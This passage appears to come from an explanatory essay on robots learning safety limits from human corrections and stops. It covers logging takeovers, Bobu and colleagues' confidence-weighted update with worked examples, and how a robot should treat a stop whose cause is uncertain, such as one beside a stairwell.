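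A reason given in words still has to become something the robot can check. RoboGuard, another system in the survey, uses a language model to apply general safety rules to the current scene. If a person is standing in an area, for example, "do not harm anyone" becomes a ban on entering that area. In tests where attackers tried to make a robot follow harmful plans, RoboGuard reduced their success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. A similar system could turn "it might fall down the stairs" into a ban on the strip of floor beside the edge. But if the stairwell was missing from its map, the ban would cover the wrong place or nothing.

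### Recording the trigger apart from the action

Designers lose evidence when they log a whole takeover only as "human correction". Gao and colleagues recommend recording what triggered the takeover, what the robot proposed to do, what it actually did and how things turned out. They also recommend separating the periods before, during and after the intervention. In their example, a robot is washing a cup, and an operator might take over to prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the wash. They distinguish protective withdrawals, which take the robot out of danger, from demonstrations of how to recover the task, because a robot should learn different things from each.

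Suppose the supervisor takes over beside the stairwell, backs the robot away for a metre, drives it round by the corridor and hands it back. The robot's position at takeover may be evidence of a boundary. Backing away shows how to leave the danger, and the drive along the corridor shows one way to complete the delivery. If all of this is labelled as good driving in the log, the robot may learn to reverse for a metre whenever it sees stairs.

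*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) found this kind of confusion in robot policies. It compared policies trained on corrections made after an error (reactive) with policies trained on corrections made before one (proactive). The reactively trained policies often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. The proactively trained policies did so less in every combination of task and number of demonstrations, under two training methods. The comparisons used only successful episodes, ten per condition, so they don't show how often either kind of policy failed.

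Proactive corrections may therefore be better for learning what to do, but they probably make the cause harder to identify. If the supervisor acts before anything goes wrong, the recording contains no error to explain the takeover, so the supervisor has to explain what prompted it. Knowing exactly when the takeover happened may not help much, since timing did little to make learned constraints more precise in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

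### Corrections that no available explanation fits

Sometimes the right explanation isn't on the robot's list, for instance when the robot has no concept of a drop. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended their 2018 method, in which a robot learns less from pushes that its known features explain badly. They assume that a person who wants to change a feature the robot knows will do so efficiently. If a push takes much more effort than the robot calculates was needed, the person was probably correcting something else.

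The robot compares the actual push $u_H$ with $u_H^*$, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and computes

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\bigl(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\bigr)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. This is the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model, which the robot now estimates instead of taking as given. A high value means that the known features explain the push well.

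For example, suppose the robot represents only a cup's height above the table, and let $k=2$ and $\lambda=1$. Someone pushes the arm 3 units down and half a unit sideways. A push of 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on height with 0.25 less squared effort, so $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 0.25) = 4$. If the person instead pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, the difference in squared effort is 16 and $\hat\beta$ is only about 0.06. The robot should suspect that the second push wasn't about height.

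It then learns in proportion to its confidence:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \alpha\,w\,\bigl(F(\xi_H) - F(\xi_R)\bigr).$$

The sign is negative because the weights now apply to costs instead of rewards. The factor $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the known features explain the push. It depends partly on the values of $\hat\beta$ in earlier trials where the researchers told people what to correct. If $w=1$, this is the ordinary update for learning from a push, and if $w=0$, the robot learns nothing.

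Bobu and colleagues calibrated the method with single pushes from twelve people, and $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting. Another twelve people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method brought the arm's motion significantly closer to the target than ordinary learning did, and its weights changed less. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding them.

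The method can pick the wrong cause when two features change together. In a related test with full demonstrations, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also kept well clear of a laptop, and the robot's model assigned high confidence to the laptop as the reason. A robot with more features will make this mistake more often, because some feature will usually fit. More varied demonstrations help, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of them.

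Low confidence also doesn't show what is missing. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, so a habit and an unknown danger could both produce a low $\hat\beta$. The calculation also needs a push with a size and direction, which a stop button doesn't provide, so the robot can't measure wasted effort from a stop.

How the robot responds to a correction it can't explain matters more than the estimate. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, while an assistive robot could ignore the input and carry on with its task. At the stairwell, carrying on would be the worst response, because the robot would be unable to explain a correction prompted by a hazard it doesn't know about. The sip-and-puff controller of Gopinath and colleagues has a safer default: it passes a command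 through unchanged when its estimate of the user's intent is uncertain.

### Acting while the cause is unknown

The robot often has to act before anyone has run these tests. Suppose the supervisor is away and the robot has an urgent run on which the shortcut would save 5 points. The robot assigns probability $q$ to the earlier stops having come from a limit. If they came from a 4-point preference instead, taking the shortcut gains 1 point overall. Avoiding the shortcut therefore loses $1-q$ points per run on average, while taking it violates a limit with probability $q$.

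A designer could put a price on the violation and compare the two. If it counts as a net loss of 99 points, the robot should cross only when

$$(1-q)\times 1 > 99\,q,$$

which means when $q$ is below 1%. But this makes the limit a price again. If crossing were worth 100 points instead of 1, the robot would accept almost a 50% chance of violating the limit. To respect a limit it isn't sure about, the robot needs a ceiling on $q$ that stays the same however much it could gain.

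If $q$ starts at 50% and can be at most 1%, one supervised pass at 7 points isn't enough, because it only lowers $q$ to 5%. A second pass lowers it to about 0.3%. This assumes that the supervisor's lapses are independent. If the supervisor was on the phone throughout both passes, they provide almost no evidence.

A designer can choose a starting probability other than 50% by looking for hazards without consulting the supervisor's stops. Gao and colleagues recommend recording each hazard with whoever or whatever it could harm, its triggers and its severity. A stop beside an open stairwell should start with a higher probability of reflecting a safety limit than a stop in an empty corridor. If the designer starts at 5% in the corridor, one stop at high stakes raises the probability only to 50%. The corridor's starting probability shouldn't be zero, because the supervisor may have seen a wet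 floor.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* points out that several learning methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. These methods implicitly permit anything those constraints don't forbid, so the policy will favour high rewards even where there is little evidence about safety. A robot that learned from corrections in the same way would treat every stop as a preference until the evidence ruled that out.

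Beside a stairwell, it is usually better to treat stops as binding until someone tests them, because a detour loses a point while a fall may destroy the robot or injure someone below. In the empty corridor, the same default could close a useful route because somebody once pressed the wrong button. The designer can limit that loss by setting a review date for each limit, when a supervisor watches the robot try the route again at a higher stake.

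Asking the supervisor before the run avoids both problems, but only if the robot can wait safely for an answer. A robot moving at 1 m/s will travel 20 metres if its supervisor takes 20 seconds to reply, so it should ask before turning into the shortcut. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that a robot needs a safe way to wait if a handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin allows.
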